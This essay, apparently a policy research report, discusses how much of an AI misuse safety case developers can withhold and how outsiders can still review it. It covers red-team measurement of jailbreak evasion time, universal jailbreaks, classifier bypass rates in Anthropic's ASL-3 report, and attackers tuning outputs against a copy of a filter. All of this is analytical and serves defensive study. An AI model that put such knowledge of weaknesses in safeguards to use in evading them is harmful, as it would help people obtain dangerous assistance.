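# Secrecy and outside review in AI safety cases: what can be withheld, and who can still challenge the argument

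## What is in an AI misuse safety case, and what in it could help an attacker?

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Engineers have long written them for nuclear plants, aircraft and railways. Since 2024, AI developers and government institutes have been drafting them for frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI systems. Part of this work covers misuse, where someone gets seriously harmful help from a model, for instance towards a biological weapon or a cyberattack. Developers try to prevent this with misuse safeguards, such as training the model to refuse, filtering requests and answers, and banning suspicious accounts. A safety case for these safeguards has to describe them, report how they performed in tests and list their residual weaknesses, meaning the known gaps they leave.

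Much of that would help an attacker, but critics who cannot see it must rely mostly on the developer's word. Nuclear regulators, chemical regulators and courts have all faced similar conflicts. Their partial solutions include editing documents before publication, showing the full version to vetted reviewers, and appointing advocates to challenge evidence the public may not see.

### The parts of a safety case

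Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, trace the formal safety case to the British nuclear industry in 1965. Under the older approach, operators showed that a design was safe by following specific design rules. After accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s, critics objected that following rules gave operators no reason to think through the safety of the whole system (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024, *Safety cases for frontier AI*). Under the safety case approach, a system counts as unsafe until its developer argues convincingly that it is safe.

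A misuse safety case starts from a top claim with a stated scope. In a sketch by Buhl and colleagues, the developer of a model open to anyone with a free account claims that the model's yearly chance of causing an event with 1,000 or more deaths is below one in ten million. Narrower claims support the top claim, and evidence (test results, expert judgements, records) supports the narrower claims. The argument explains why each layer is enough to establish the layer above, but authors can easily leave it out. Feakins and colleagues point to a published template for AI cyber risk that puts evidence directly under a claim, with no explanation of why the evidence should establish the claim.

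A defeater is a reason to doubt a step of the argument. *Assurance 2.0* (2020), a manifesto on assurance methods, distinguishes undercutting defeaters, which show that the evidence is too weak for the claim, from rebutting defeaters, which are evidence that the claim is false. The claim that a filter holds is undercut if testers attacked it for only one afternoon, and rebutted if a user has already got past it. Under the method in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025), a defeater that reviewers can neither refute nor confirm leaves its claim unsupported, along with every claim above it, including the top-level claim.

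Frontier developers turned to safety cases because it was getting harder to argue that their models were not capable enough to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, wrote in 2024 that lack of capability was the cleanest reason to expect no catastrophe from current models, and that more capable models would need new arguments. Anthropic and Google DeepMind both included safety cases in their safety frameworks, and the British government's AI Security Institute made them a research agenda the same year. For misuse, the replacement argument is usually that the safeguards work. *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the research group FAR.AI, found large differences in robustness between providers, with multiple frontier models falling short of its minimal standard.

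Buhl and colleagues concede that there is little empirical evidence that safety cases make systems safer, although most practitioners think the method works. Critics say it creates false assurance. Feakins and colleagues, writing from safety engineering, object that frontier AI cases rely mainly on tests done around the time of release, whereas the case for an aircraft engine draws on decisions made throughout its development. They warn of "paper safety", a bureaucratic exercise that rubber-stamps a conclusion. Outsiders will struggle to detect paper safety if the parts of the document that would reveal it are missing.

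### A worked example

*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) presents a safety case for an imaginary developer. It builds on the five-step process in the AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation*. The institute, which took part in the work, explains in *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* that it wanted one continuous argument from test results to the release decision instead of disconnected pieces of evidence.

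The top claim is that the assistant, with its safeguards, does not raise the expected amount of large-scale harm above a threshold T. This rests on three claims: the assistant could push risk above T only by helping novices along one known pathway to harm; the safeguards and the developer's policies keep the risk from that pathway below T; and the safeguards will stay in place. A novice here means someone with little or no relevant experience and less than $30,000. The first claim therefore excludes skilled and well-funded groups, based on expert assessment of the capability tests.

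The developer then measures the effort needed to get round the safeguards. Experts compile a set of harmful requests that represents the pathway. A red team, people whom the developer pays to attack its safeguards, tries to get those requests answered. A grader scores each answer from 0 to 1, where 1 means as helpful as the model would be with no safeguards. Each team member's work yields a curve of requests fulfilled against time spent. Account bans would keep interrupting this test, so the developer measures their effect separately. A second team tries to get past the identity checks, and the developer adjusts the main curves to include the time that bans would have added.

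An "uplift model" turns the curves into risk. Experts estimate the number of misuse attempts per year (*a*), the damage from a successful one (*D*), how long people are willing to keep trying (a distribution *f(t)*) and the chance of success after time *t* (a curve *p(t)*). The yearly risk is then

R = a · D · ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

and the uplift is the risk with the safeguarded assistant minus the risk with no assistant at all. (The printed equation for the no-assistant case contains the curve for the unprotected assistant, apparently a slip.) Safeguards enter as delay. If a user of the unprotected model makes *Q* useful requests a day, then *r* requests take *r/Q* days; with safeguards they take *r/Q + E(r)*, where *E(r)* is the time spent on evasion. With invented numbers: 50 requests at ten a day take five days, and if evasion costs another 20, the user reaches on day 25 the chance of success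 that the unprotected model would have given on day five. Many people will have given up by then, and the whole protective effect in the model comes from their doing so.

Clymer and colleagues list six assumptions behind the model, including that attempts are independent of one another and that the assistant affects risk only through the time an attempt takes. They say that some of these assumptions are false but that a developer can make all of them conservative. They also call the model a toy model with highly uncertain parameters.

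People will find new ways around the safeguards after release, so the developer keeps the red team working and commits to repairing the safeguards or restricting access within one month of a forecast that risk will pass T. To check whether a month is short enough, the paper simulates the sudden appearance of a universal jailbreak, a technique that makes the model answer almost any question as if it had no safeguards. With the example's parameters, risk takes three months to pass T. The paper acknowledges that this reasoning fails for harms that need only a few requests or a few days.

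### Hazards and adversaries

Safety cases have traditionally dealt mostly with accidents. Publishing the rate at which a pump's seals wear out does not change that rate, but the failure rate of a safeguard against misuse depends partly on what people seeking harmful help know. How much secrecy slows them in practice is an empirical question. Feakins and colleagues note that safety cases and security cases have historically been separate domains, despite efforts to join them. A misuse safety case applies the form of a safety case to a security problem.

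Failure rates also combine differently when there is an attacker. If two independent barriers each fail once in a hundred demands, an engineer can expect both to fail together once in ten thousand. But an attacker who knows about both will look for an approach that gets past the pair, so the two rates can no longer be multiplied. And because attackers share what they find, a single discovery can cut the evasion time for all of them.

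Tests of the safeguards therefore have to account for what attackers know. Clymer and colleagues require that the red team have at least as much information about the safeguards as novices will have. Their example of a failure is a developer that plans to describe its safeguards after release but withholds the description from its testers. An uninformed team lacks information that attackers could later get, so its result holds only while the safeguards stay secret. Testing with a fully informed team will probably make the safeguards look weaker, but the result will still hold if the details leak.

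### Six kinds of content

A misuse safety case contains six kinds of information: the argument's structure and risk thresholds, capability results, safeguard design, test results, remaining weaknesses, and plans for responding to failures. These differ a good deal in how they could help an attacker.

The structure and thresholds of a safety case give an attacker almost no help. Clymer and colleagues published theirs claim by claim, with letters in place of the class of risk and the pathway. The pathway's name is perhaps the only sensitive item, since it reveals which route to mass harm the experts take most seriously. Critics need the structure and thresholds first, to check whether the claims support the conclusion, whether the risk threshold T is tolerable, and whether the case should exclude skilled groups.

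An attacker can learn from capability results which model is worth the effort and at what stage of a project it helps. A critic wants to check the same results because, if the tests understate what the unprotected model can do, every later figure will be too low. Opinions differ on whether to publish them. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025) sets a standard for reporting chemical and biological evaluations transparently in developers' model reports, with criteria that third parties can apply. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (2024) lists the results of biological risk evaluations as information for "Government actors only".

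How much a description of safeguards helps an attacker depends on its level of detail. Attackers will already expect a developer to use refusal training, filters and bans. They would learn more from the settings, such as what triggers a log entry or how many suspicious requests lead to a ban. A critic needs enough detail to judge whether the layers of protection fail independently and whether the tested system matches the one on sale. The same model may also reach users through several platforms with different protections, so GovAI's *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, a 2026 report from an AI governance research centre, calls for a separate account of each major deployment. These accounts would help customers and critics, but they would also show attackers which deployments are least protected.

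Test results show attackers how much effort it takes to evade the safeguards. If evasion is easy, publishing the results invites attempts, but a good result may discourage them and so reduce risk. GovAI wants developers to report how easily users can bypass the safeguards and how the model performs once they have. A critic also needs to know who the red team were, how the developer paid them and whether they held shares in the company, since a team with a stake in the release has a reason to try less hard. None of those facts about the red team helps an attacker. Records of successful attacks clearly would help, and the harmful requests used in testing may be hazardous too. Clymer and colleagues suggest that a developer may have to give even its red team a milder set of requests, and then justify the substitution.

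Secrecy and outside review conflict over residual weaknesses. Safety depends on *E(r)*, the time a novice loses in looking for a gap, and a published list of gaps would save the novice that time. In the extreme case, publishing a true safety case could make it false. But these weaknesses are also the defeaters the developer already knows about, and a critic has to learn whether the developer closed each one, tolerated it or explained it away. *Defeater Cards* (2026) calls for a written rationale whenever an author raises or dismisses a defeater, and treats dismissals as the reasoning reviewers most need to audit. The kind of weakness and the reason for accepting it will often be safer to share than the weakness itself, though if the gap is narrow, its kind may reveal most of the secret.

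An attacker can learn from a response plan how long a newly found hole is likely to stay open and what sort of activity sets off an alarm. A critic needs to know whether the developer would respond fast enough. If the developer expects to respond within one month and its simulation allows three, the margin is comfortable, but nobody can check it without both figures and the assumptions behind the simulation.

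### Three motives for withholding

A developer may withhold a passage because it would endanger the public, because a rival could profit from it, or because it would embarrass the company. American transport law distinguishes between these reasons. The U.S. Code's *Title 49* lists revealing trade secrets and harming transportation safety as separate grounds for non-disclosure, and does not authorize using the label "sensitive security information" to prevent embarrassment, conceal an administrative error or restrain competition.

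In 2008 an explosion at a Bayer CropScience plant in West Virginia killed two workers. According to the Senate Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation, in *American Communities' Right to Public Information Act* (2010), Bayer's chief executive later testified that the company had used the security label partly to avoid public disclosure and debate about the large quantities of methyl isocyanate, a toxic chemical, that it stored above ground there.

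A poor red-team result can fall under all three headings at once. One rough test is whether the developer would have withheld the same figure had it been good. A company that publishes its strong scores and calls its weak ones hazardous invites suspicion, but it may be right, because a result showing that safeguards are easy to evade is more useful to an attacker than one showing that they are hard to evade. Residual weaknesses that are more dangerous to disclose also tend to be more embarrassing, so the developer's stated reason is little help in judging whether the secrecy is justified, and somebody without a stake in the answer has to read the passage.

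### Who reads it, and to decide what

The first reader is the developer's own leadership, which uses the case to decide whether to release the model. A regulator may have to decide whether the developer has met its legal duties or whether to permit the release, and may need all six kinds of content to do so. A customer deciding whether to depend on the model for a product wants to know how often the safeguards block innocent requests and whether the response plan could cut off access at short notice. Independent experts have to judge whether the argument holds, so they need access to the evidence and time to look for defeaters (reasons the argument could fail).

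Members of the public decide whether to use the system, what rules to ask for and how far to trust the people who checked it. Buhl and colleagues observe that safety cases may be long, technical and not fully public, so third parties will find it hard to tell whether a regulator reviews them properly. They suggest that regulators publish guidance on how they review cases, explain individual decisions or submit to audits themselves.

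## Does keeping safeguard details secret make attacks harder?

A developer that withholds the details of its misuse safeguards expects this to slow attackers down. Computer scientists dismissively call relying on attackers' ignorance of how a protection works "security by obscurity", while armies routinely rely on such ignorance, for example by hiding maps of their minefields. Whether secrecy suits an AI safeguard depends largely on how much attackers learn from their attempts and how quickly the developer can fix the weaknesses they find.

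### What Kerckhoffs's principle covers

In an 1883 article on military ciphers, the Dutch cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs set out the principle that a cipher system should stay secure even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key, a value that users choose and can replace. The Cambridge security researcher Ross Anderson writes in *Open and Closed Systems are Equivalent (that is, in an ideal world)* that cryptographers have worked under this assumption since the nineteenth century.

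Under Kerckhoffs's principle, a cipher's security may depend only on keeping the key secret. The principle is a standard for design and doesn't require publication, so an army can follow it and still classify its cipher machines, as long as capturing one wouldn't expose every message.

Cryptographic keys make good secrets because users can easily replace a leaked one, and because an attacker who guesses wrong learns nothing useful about the right key if the cipher is sound. Most misuse safeguards have nothing comparable. A filter separates harmful requests from harmless ones, and where it draws the line is part of its design. If attackers learn where the line is, the developer can move it, but doing so would probably block more innocent users. Attackers can also learn from wrong guesses, since each refusal is evidence of where the line is.

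A developer who strictly applied Kerckhoffs's principle would have to show that its safeguards hold against someone who has read their full description. Clymer and colleagues require only that a red team know at least as much as novices will, so a developer may rely on a detail staying secret if it will in fact stay secret.

### First attacks and repeated attacks

Swire (2004), in *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security*, tries to explain why computer experts and soldiers disagree about secrecy. His mailing-list post announcing the article, *New paper on Security and Obscurity* (2004), contrasts the computing slogan "there is no security through obscurity" with the wartime slogan "loose lips sink ships." He argues that each slogan suits a different kind of attack.

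Hidden mines work well against troops attacking a hill for the first time, because the troops may get only one attempt and may die learning where the mines are. Software is attacked repeatedly, and most attacks take few resources. An attacker who fails can change one thing and try again, so a hidden defence soon stops being a surprise. Swire's model includes a variable, L, for how much an attacker learns from each attack, but *Swire on Disclosure* (Shostack + Friends Blog, 2004) points out that he ranks his factors only as high or low, without numbers.

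He also considers what the defender could learn from outsiders. Publishing source code can bring in programmers who find and fix flaws, but an army that published the positions of its mines would get little useful advice.

By this reasoning, a chatbot on a company's servers resembles software, because an attacker can try repeatedly with little effort and see the answer each time. But some of the protection may come from monitoring. If a suspicious request is logged with no visible response, the attacker learns nothing until the developer closes the account, and by then the developer may have linked it to other accounts. Swire finds that secrecy helps a great deal in surveillance. The case for withholding what triggers an alarm is therefore stronger than the case for withholding the fact that a model refuses certain requests, which any user can quickly discover.

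### A weakness that many people are looking for

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a safeguard has one hidden weakness and that each group looking for it has a 2% chance of finding it in any month. If one group is looking, the weakness has a 94% chance (0.98³) of staying hidden for three months. If 50 groups are looking independently, that chance is 36% (0.98⁵⁰) after one month and 5% (0.98¹⁵⁰) after three. Discovery becomes more likely than not after almost three years with one group and after about three weeks with 50.

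Suppose the developer could halve each group's chance to 1% by withholding the design. With 50 groups searching, the probability that the weakness would go unfound for three months would rise from 0.05 to 0.22, and the time by which it had an even chance of being found would move from three weeks to six. The extra three weeks are useful if the developer spends them looking for the weakness, but make little difference if it has already decided to leave the weakness in place for a year.

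The effect of a discovery depends on whether the finder shares it. If everyone keeps quiet, about three of the 50 groups will have found the weakness after three months (at the original 2%). If the first finder posts it online, all 50 have it at once. But the developer can also read the post and start on a repair, so the weakness will probably be usable for less time than if the finder had kept quiet and used it until the monitoring caught it.

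Some of the groups may be researchers who report what they find to the developer. If 25 of the 50 are, the developer has a roughly even chance of learning about the weakness before any hostile group does. The formula assumes that groups search independently. Fifty groups that copied one another's methods would be less likely to find the weakness than the formula implies, though groups could find it sooner if they shared partial results.

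### Anderson's equivalence argument

Keeping a design secret slows down people who look for flaws in order to fix them, as well as attackers. Anderson based a theorem on this in 2002. He argued that, under the standard assumptions about how software becomes more reliable, whether a system is open or closed makes no difference to its security in the long run.

A large program contains many flaws, some easy to find and some hard. If flaw *i* turns up at a rate *Eᵢ*, the chance that it survives *t* hours of random testing is e^(−Eᵢt). Testers remove the easy flaws first and the hard ones linger, so reliability improves slowly. Over a wide range of *t*, the rate at which the program fails is roughly

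K / t

where *K* depends on the quality of the original code. Ten times as much testing leaves a tenth of the failures.

Closing the system makes each flaw *λ* times harder to find. (Anderson cites an estimate of between 3 and 5 for mature software.) If the defenders have already tested for *t* hours with full access, attackers without access will succeed at a rate of only *K/(λt)*, and secrecy has cut the danger by a factor of *λ*. But if the defenders' testers also had to work without access, their *t* hours achieved only as much as *t/λ* hours of open testing. Putting that into the formula gives

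K / (λ · t/λ) = K / t

and the *λ* cancels. The attackers search more slowly, but the defenders have left them more to find.

An AI developer will want to claim the factor *λ* because its own red team sees the full design and attackers do not. Anderson argues that for commercial software, even if *λ* were 100, tens of thousands of outside testers working without access would soon contribute far more than the staff did. He adds that evaluators paid by the vendor are often much worse at finding flaws than the people who attack a product after release. So the developer can claim *λ* only if its informed testers find most of the flaws, which a developer with six well-briefed testers and millions of users would struggle to show.

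The theorem assumes that a system has many flaws, that these are independent and statistically alike, that testers find them at random, and that developers fix them immediately. Anderson says that real systems violate these assumptions and describes more than a dozen ways they do so.

Attackers have an advantage whether the system is open or closed, because they need to find only one flaw. If a program has a million flaws, each of which would take a billion hours of testing to find on average, an attacker will find one after about 1,000 hours. A defender who has searched for a million hours has about one chance in a thousand of having already found that flaw. Language models accept almost any text as input, so their safeguards may well have too many rare failures for anyone to remove one at a time.

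Flaws can also be related, so that one discovery leads to the next. Anderson's example is the processors that banks use to protect cash-machine PINs. Banks had used them for about twenty years, but the design was fairly obscure and few people outside the payment industry had looked at it. After researchers published the first attacks in late 2000, many more followed quickly, and the technology became largely ineffective. Obscurity may have kept attackers away for those twenty years, but it also kept away the people who would have exposed the problem while fewer banks depended on the devices.

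Vendors do not always fix the flaws they know about. In Anderson's experience, companies prefer to keep quiet about them until publicity forces them to ship repairs. One vendor spent the whole grace period before publication arguing about which department was to blame.

### What happened when people disclosed software flaws

Publishing a flaw can help attackers who would otherwise have missed it, but it can also lead to repairs that would have come late or never. Researchers have tried to estimate both effects.

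Anderson reports a 2004 analysis in which Eric Rescorla used databases of known vulnerabilities to track how many of the flaws introduced in a given year were discovered in each later year. If finding and fixing flaws used up the supply, discoveries should have fallen off. They declined slowly, and may not have declined at all after allowing for possible sampling bias. Rescorla concluded that fixing one flaw leaves the software about as easy to attack as before, while announcing it makes attacks trivial against everyone who has not yet installed the fix. He therefore argued for delaying disclosure.

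Ashish Arora, Rahul Telang and Hao Xu, writing for the same 2004 workshop, argued that disclosure should come sooner or that vendors should carry more liability. Their disagreement with Rescorla depends partly on how vendors behave under pressure. Anderson thought that opinion was moving towards publication after a fixed notice period, because vendors might do little without that threat. An older study of IBM's mainframe operating systems gives this some support. It found that the company fixed a bug the eighth time someone reported it.

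Windows and GNU/Linux offered a rough comparison of closed and open software. When Anderson wrote, each had about fifty reported vulnerabilities a year. Windows had perhaps 10 to 20 times as many users, so by the formula it should have been 10 to 20 times more reliable. Anderson inferred that better initial code or more effective testing made up the difference for GNU/Linux. The comparison is weak because the two systems differed in much besides openness and the figures count reported flaws, not successful attacks. Anderson suggested that following a single program that had split into open and closed versions would be a cleaner test.

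He also observed that most network attacks at the time used flaws that were already public and already had a fix. Disclosure did help attackers, but mostly against people who had not updated. This affects how far the lesson applies to AI, because a company that runs a model on its own servers does not have to wait for users to install a fix.

Attempts to suppress information about a flaw can also backfire. In February 2003 Citibank obtained an injunction against reporting on cash-machine vulnerabilities that Anderson and two colleagues had disclosed as expert witnesses. The researchers had rushed out a technical report in the days before the hearing, and readers downloaded it more than 110,000 times.

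### Why AI may differ from software

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could write plausible text, and withheld the larger versions because it feared misuse. Drawing on computer security, critics argued that attackers would build their own models, that defenders needed access to GPT-2 to prepare, and that secrecy is not an effective defense. Later that year, two master's students at Brown University reproduced GPT-2 and published their version to show that withholding it was futile.

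Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, objected that these arguments came from a field where flaws are unusually easy to fix. Programmers can often write a software patch within weeks and distribute it over the internet, and the patch removes the flaw completely. Other fields lack such easy fixes. In 2003 a researcher showed how to derive a building's master key from an ordinary key, and the only complete fix was to stop using master-key systems. Instructions for enriching uranium help people build a bomb but not a shelter against one.

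Shevlane and Dafoe compare how much a publication helps attackers with how much it helps defenders. For each group, they consider who would have obtained the knowledge anyway and who is able to use it. The people who gain most are in a "Goldilocks zone", skilled enough to apply the knowledge but not to discover it. For defenders, it also matters whether a solution exists and how hard it is to spread. Shevlane and Dafoe reply to the Brown students' point that all potential wrongdoers should be considered, and that many of them have less talent and computing power than the most capable.

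One paper tentatively concludes that publication will do net harm to security in a significant fraction of cases in AI, and more often than in computer security. Much of its argument concerns AI that exploits ordinary social habits. For example, criminals had used artificial speech to imitate a chief executive on the phone, and no software patch can fix people's tendency to trust a familiar voice.

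When a misuse safeguard has a weakness, the company that controls the product may be able to repair it for all users at once. By Shevlane and Dafoe's criteria, this makes the weakness closer to a software flaw than to a voice-cloning tool, and strengthens the case for disclosure. The exception is the residual weaknesses in a safety case, which a developer may have left open because closing them would cost too much or because nobody knows how. Publishing one of those is more like publishing the master-key technique.

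Secrecy could also hinder the novices whom Clymer and colleagues worry about. They are unlikely to find a subtle weakness themselves, but they may be able to follow a description of one.

Shevlane and Dafoe also describe an experiment with Grover, a model that wrote fake news articles and could detect them. The Grover team ran the model's output through the detector and kept only the articles that passed. These were harder to detect, unless the detector then trained on many of them. Anyone with a copy of a filter can likewise practise against it in private, where the developer cannot see or ban them. A developer therefore has good reason to withhold the filter itself, even if it publishes the filter's purpose and failure rate.

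### Remote access, quick repair and shared weaknesses

Remote access mostly makes secrecy more effective. People who use a hosted model cannot inspect its filters, and their attempts can be traced to an account. But they can keep trying until bans stop them, and they may learn something from each reply. The less the developer's monitoring catches, the closer this comes to Swire's repeated attack, in which secrecy becomes less useful as attackers learn.

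The case for openness is stronger when the developer can quickly fix the weaknesses that outsiders report. A developer that can in fact respond within a month, as the hypothetical one in Clymer and colleagues' example promises to, loses much less from disclosure than one that cannot. But some weaknesses are hard to fix. Shevlane and Dafoe ask whether a weakness is "baked into the fundamentals of the system" or whether a superficial change would remove it. Changing a filter's settings may be superficial, but changing how a model responds to a whole style of request may require new training, with side effects that the developer has to test. If anyone can download a model's weights, the developer cannot recall the copies already in circulation, so a published weakness may stay open in them indefinitely.

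If several models share a weakness, a report about one of them helps attackers against all of them, and one company's quick fix does not protect the others' users. FAR.AI found in 2026 that robustness differed between providers, which suggests that this danger varies, since a technique that defeats one company's safeguards may fail against another's. Even with a single model, a developer might fix a weakness in its own app while a partner's service stays exposed, so there is a case for withholding the details until every affected service has been fixed.

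A developer could estimate how much secrecy slows attackers by running the red-team test of Clymer and colleagues twice, once with a team that has the full description of the safeguards and once with a comparable team that has only public information. The second team's evasion time divided by the first's would be an estimate of *λ*. A ratio near one would mean that publishing the description barely helps attackers. If the ratio were ten, the developer would have a serious argument for withholding the description, but would also depend heavily on nobody leaking it. Either result would be stronger evidence in a safety case than an unsupported statement that disclosure would help attackers.

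### The bird flu papers of 2011 and 2012

Redacted publication has been tried in biology. In late 2011, *Science* and *Nature* each had a paper on H5N1 bird flu awaiting publication. The virus had killed more than half of the few people known to have caught it but did not spread between humans. Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin had each made mutated forms that spread through the air between ferrets, the usual stand-in for humans in influenza research.

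The US government referred the papers to the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), which had no legal power to stop publication or require changes (Epstein, 2025, *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens*). The board recommended that the journals print the general conclusions but leave out the methods and other details that would let someone repeat the experiments. According to NIH's *Press Statement on the NSABB Review of H5N1 Research* (2011), the government was also working on secure access to the full details for people with a legitimate need, since those tracking the virus in the wild might benefit from knowing which mutations to look for.

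Scientific American's *Research on Highly Contagious Avian Flu Now Likely to Be Published* reports that the editors of both journals agreed in principle to redact the bird flu papers, on condition that the government created a way to send the full versions to researchers and health officials who needed them. Nobody had built such a system, although officials had had some warning that it would be needed. John Steinbruner, an arms-control scholar, had studied a similar scenario about five years earlier and realised that the government would have to build one, according to Scientific American's *Call to Censor Bird Flu Studies Draws Fire*.

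In February 2012 the World Health Organization brought 22 experts, including Fouchier and Kawaoka, to Geneva. CIDRAP's *WHO H5N1 study group extends moratorium, calls for full publication* (2012) reported that the group favoured publishing the full results later and judged selective sharing impractical. Export-control law was among the obstacles. Michael Imperiale, a member of the advisory board, told WGBH's *Bird Flu Studies Mired in Export Control Law Limbo* (2012) that the government had led the board to expect a way to share the details with those who needed them. The government's message had changed by the board's March meeting. Dutch controls were still blocking one of the manuscripts in April, according to WRVO (2012).

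The board met again on 29 and 30 March to consider revised versions. This time it voted unanimously to publish Kawaoka's paper in full and by 12 to 6 to publish the data, methods and conclusions of Fouchier's, after some scientific corrections. NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012) gives the majority's reasons. The revised papers did not appear to enable harm in the near term, because the mutations did not seem to produce a virus that was both highly dangerous and able to spread through the air. New information suggested that knowing the mutations could help with surveillance. If the United States seemed to be withholding useful health information from other countries, it might also damage the cooperation that pandemic preparation depends on.

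The six dissenters thought Fouchier's paper did give immediate help to someone seeking to do harm, and they doubted that the surveillance systems of the time could make quick use of the mutations. All 18 people had access to the same manuscripts and to a classified briefing on the security risks, yet they split two to one over whether the paper was dangerous. Outsiders could not examine the briefing or the unpublished data on the virus's spread that the board also considered.

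Kenneth Berns, a board member, gave a further reason for the reversal in *One Study, Two Paths* (2012). He said the board's members had found that "they couldn't make redaction work" because there was no good international channel for sharing the details and no agency was willing to run one. The official findings do not list this among the majority's reasons for publishing, though both sides of the board called for such a channel. The two accounts are compatible, because a moderate risk of misuse is easier to accept if the alternative to full publication is that health laboratories never see the details.

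Both studies appeared in full in May and June 2012, so the episode doesn't show whether redaction would have slowed down anyone who wanted to misuse them. It is evidence of how hard it is to get redacted details to legitimate readers when they are many and far apart. The people who could use the flu papers worked in laboratories and health ministries around the world, under different export laws. An AI developer with a restricted annex, the part of a safety case reserved for a regulator or approved reviewers, might need to reach only a few dozen people, perhaps in one country. That would be much easier, but someone still has to choose the readers, settle the legal terms and run the channel, preferably before the developer decides what to cut.

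NSABB's later *Draft Report on HPAI H5N1 Research that May Warrant Alternative Communication* (2012) lists four attributes of research that might justify restriction: it creates a risk of substantial harm, the harm could come soon, countermeasures are lacking or weak, and misuse would take little further information or expertise. Details of a universal jailbreak with no fix could meet all four if the affected model were capable enough, while a description of a filter's general purpose would probably meet none. The board added that one attribute might outweigh the rest, and that informed people would judge the attributes differently. It left for further discussion how to design a channel for controlled access.

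## What have AI developers withheld, and what reasons do they give?

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 with stronger protections than any of its earlier models had, because it could not rule out that the model would significantly help people with basic scientific training obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) defends these protections, which the company calls AI Safety Level 3, or ASL-3. The public report is a redacted version of an internal one, so it shows fairly directly what a developer will and will not publish about its misuse safeguards.

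### The ASL-3 safeguards report

A notice on the second page lists three kinds of material that the internal version covers in more detail: proprietary information, information that could help attackers, and preliminary analyses that the company was still refining. Neither danger nor commercial interest explains why the company withheld the preliminary analyses. An unfinished analysis can mislead readers, but it may also contain the first sign of a weakness.

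A good deal remains. Anthropic names its main safeguards:

- classifiers, which are separate models that read requests and answers in real time and block harmful ones
- slower monitoring after the fact
- manual vetting of customers who need an exemption from the classifiers
- rewards of $1,500 to $26,000 for reporting a universal jailbreak
- contractors who watch forums and black markets
- a repair plan whose quicker fixes often take one to ten days

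Anthropic also published test results. In a public challenge, 339 people got past the classifiers on the first of eight questions about chemical weapons. Four of them went on to complete all eight, taking about 50 hours each on average. Anthropic warns that this test used earlier classifiers, and that the ones it deployed were smaller and tuned to block fewer innocent requests. A footnote in Anthropic's companion document, *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), adds that the deployed classifiers at first covered only biological weapons, not the chemical weapons used in the test.

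Anthropic reported that the classifiers it was about to release blocked 99.7% of some 10,000 automated attacks, so about 30 got through. The attacks were built from 25 biology questions and all used known techniques. In a separate trial, eight novices with a working jailbreak did no better at planning how to acquire a virus than eight who had only internet search. With groups that small, the trial could easily have missed a modest advantage.

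Anthropic even quantified a remaining weakness. It expected a highly effective universal jailbreak to be publicly available on one day in every five to ten, or less often, which is at most 73 days a year. The company considered this tolerable because it believed that an attacker would need help over weeks or months and that fixes would repeatedly cut off that help. It conceded that someone might get a useful plan in a short session and carry it out without the model, and that its protection against this is weaker.

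Much therefore depends on whether making a weapon really does need such prolonged help, and the public version gives no further detail on this. An appendix lists the evidence for each of the seven criteria that Anthropic's policy set for ASL-3. One criterion required a compelling case that the company had mapped out the ways an attacker could catastrophically misuse the model, but details of the threat models are listed as internal only. Another required Anthropic to document how the safeguards would hold on partners' platforms. Anthropic says it has done so but will not share the documentation, for confidentiality reasons.

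In the companion document, Anthropic explains more fully that it withheld the threat models because specific details might make attempts at misuse more likely. It instead gives a summary claim that the processes take a lot of knowledge and skill and often fail, and that most of the help an AI could give would involve repeated exchanges over a long time. It names Deloitte and SecureBio among the experts it consulted. An outside biologist can see the assumption and who supported it, but not the pathways that would show whether it is right. This is a material redaction, meaning one that removes something a reader needs to judge the conclusion.

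The companion document supplies some of the missing information about partners' platforms. A table describes the classifiers and access controls as consistent across platforms, and monitoring and repair as having "some technical implementation differences". So Anthropic was able to publish a summary after all, while leaving out the details of those differences, which could help attackers find the weakest platform.

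Apart from the opening notice and those two entries, the text doesn't show where Anthropic cut material. A reader of the pages on repairs cannot tell whether a figure is missing because the company removed it or because nobody worked it out. The notice is better than a silent omission because readers know that a fuller version exists, but they don't know which claims the missing material would have supported or weakened.

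### Anthropic's redaction rules in 2026

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version that took effect on 8 July, sets out rules for redacting Risk Reports. Anthropic publishes these every three to six months to assess the catastrophic risks from all its models together. Section 3.5 lists four grounds for redaction:

- complying with the law, including export controls, national security restrictions and contracts with third parties
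- protecting intellectual property, such as training methods and other confidential business information
- protecting public safety, by withholding information that people could exploit to cause harm
- protecting the privacy of individuals

Anthropic's grounds for redaction are broad, and it says it may also redact for other reasons. Contracts fit oddly under legal compliance, because a developer that chooses to promise a partner secrecy creates its own legal reason to redact. Section 3.5 has no rule against using a ground to avoid embarrassment, unlike the American transport law on sensitive security information. Elsewhere in the policy, however, Anthropic says it intends its Risk Reports to be candid.

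Anthropic commits to disclosing in the public version that each redaction exists. Its commitment to explain redactions is weaker, since it will only "aim to give a brief justification", which in many cases will be very high-level. The duty to disclose redactions was new in July, but Anthropic considers that its previous report already met it. In the contents list of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in February, entry 7.7 reads only "[Appendix redacted]", with no title. The list still shows that the appendix came between one on levels of protection and one on securing model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model.

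In its risk report on Claude Mythos Preview, a later and more capable model, Anthropic said it redacted text that would either increase the risk of misuse or reveal more commercially sensitive information than the public benefit justified. By giving the second reason, Anthropic usefully acknowledged that commercial secrecy has to be weighed against public benefit. But readers cannot tell from this explanation which reason applies to which passage, and those are the two motives a critic most wants to separate.

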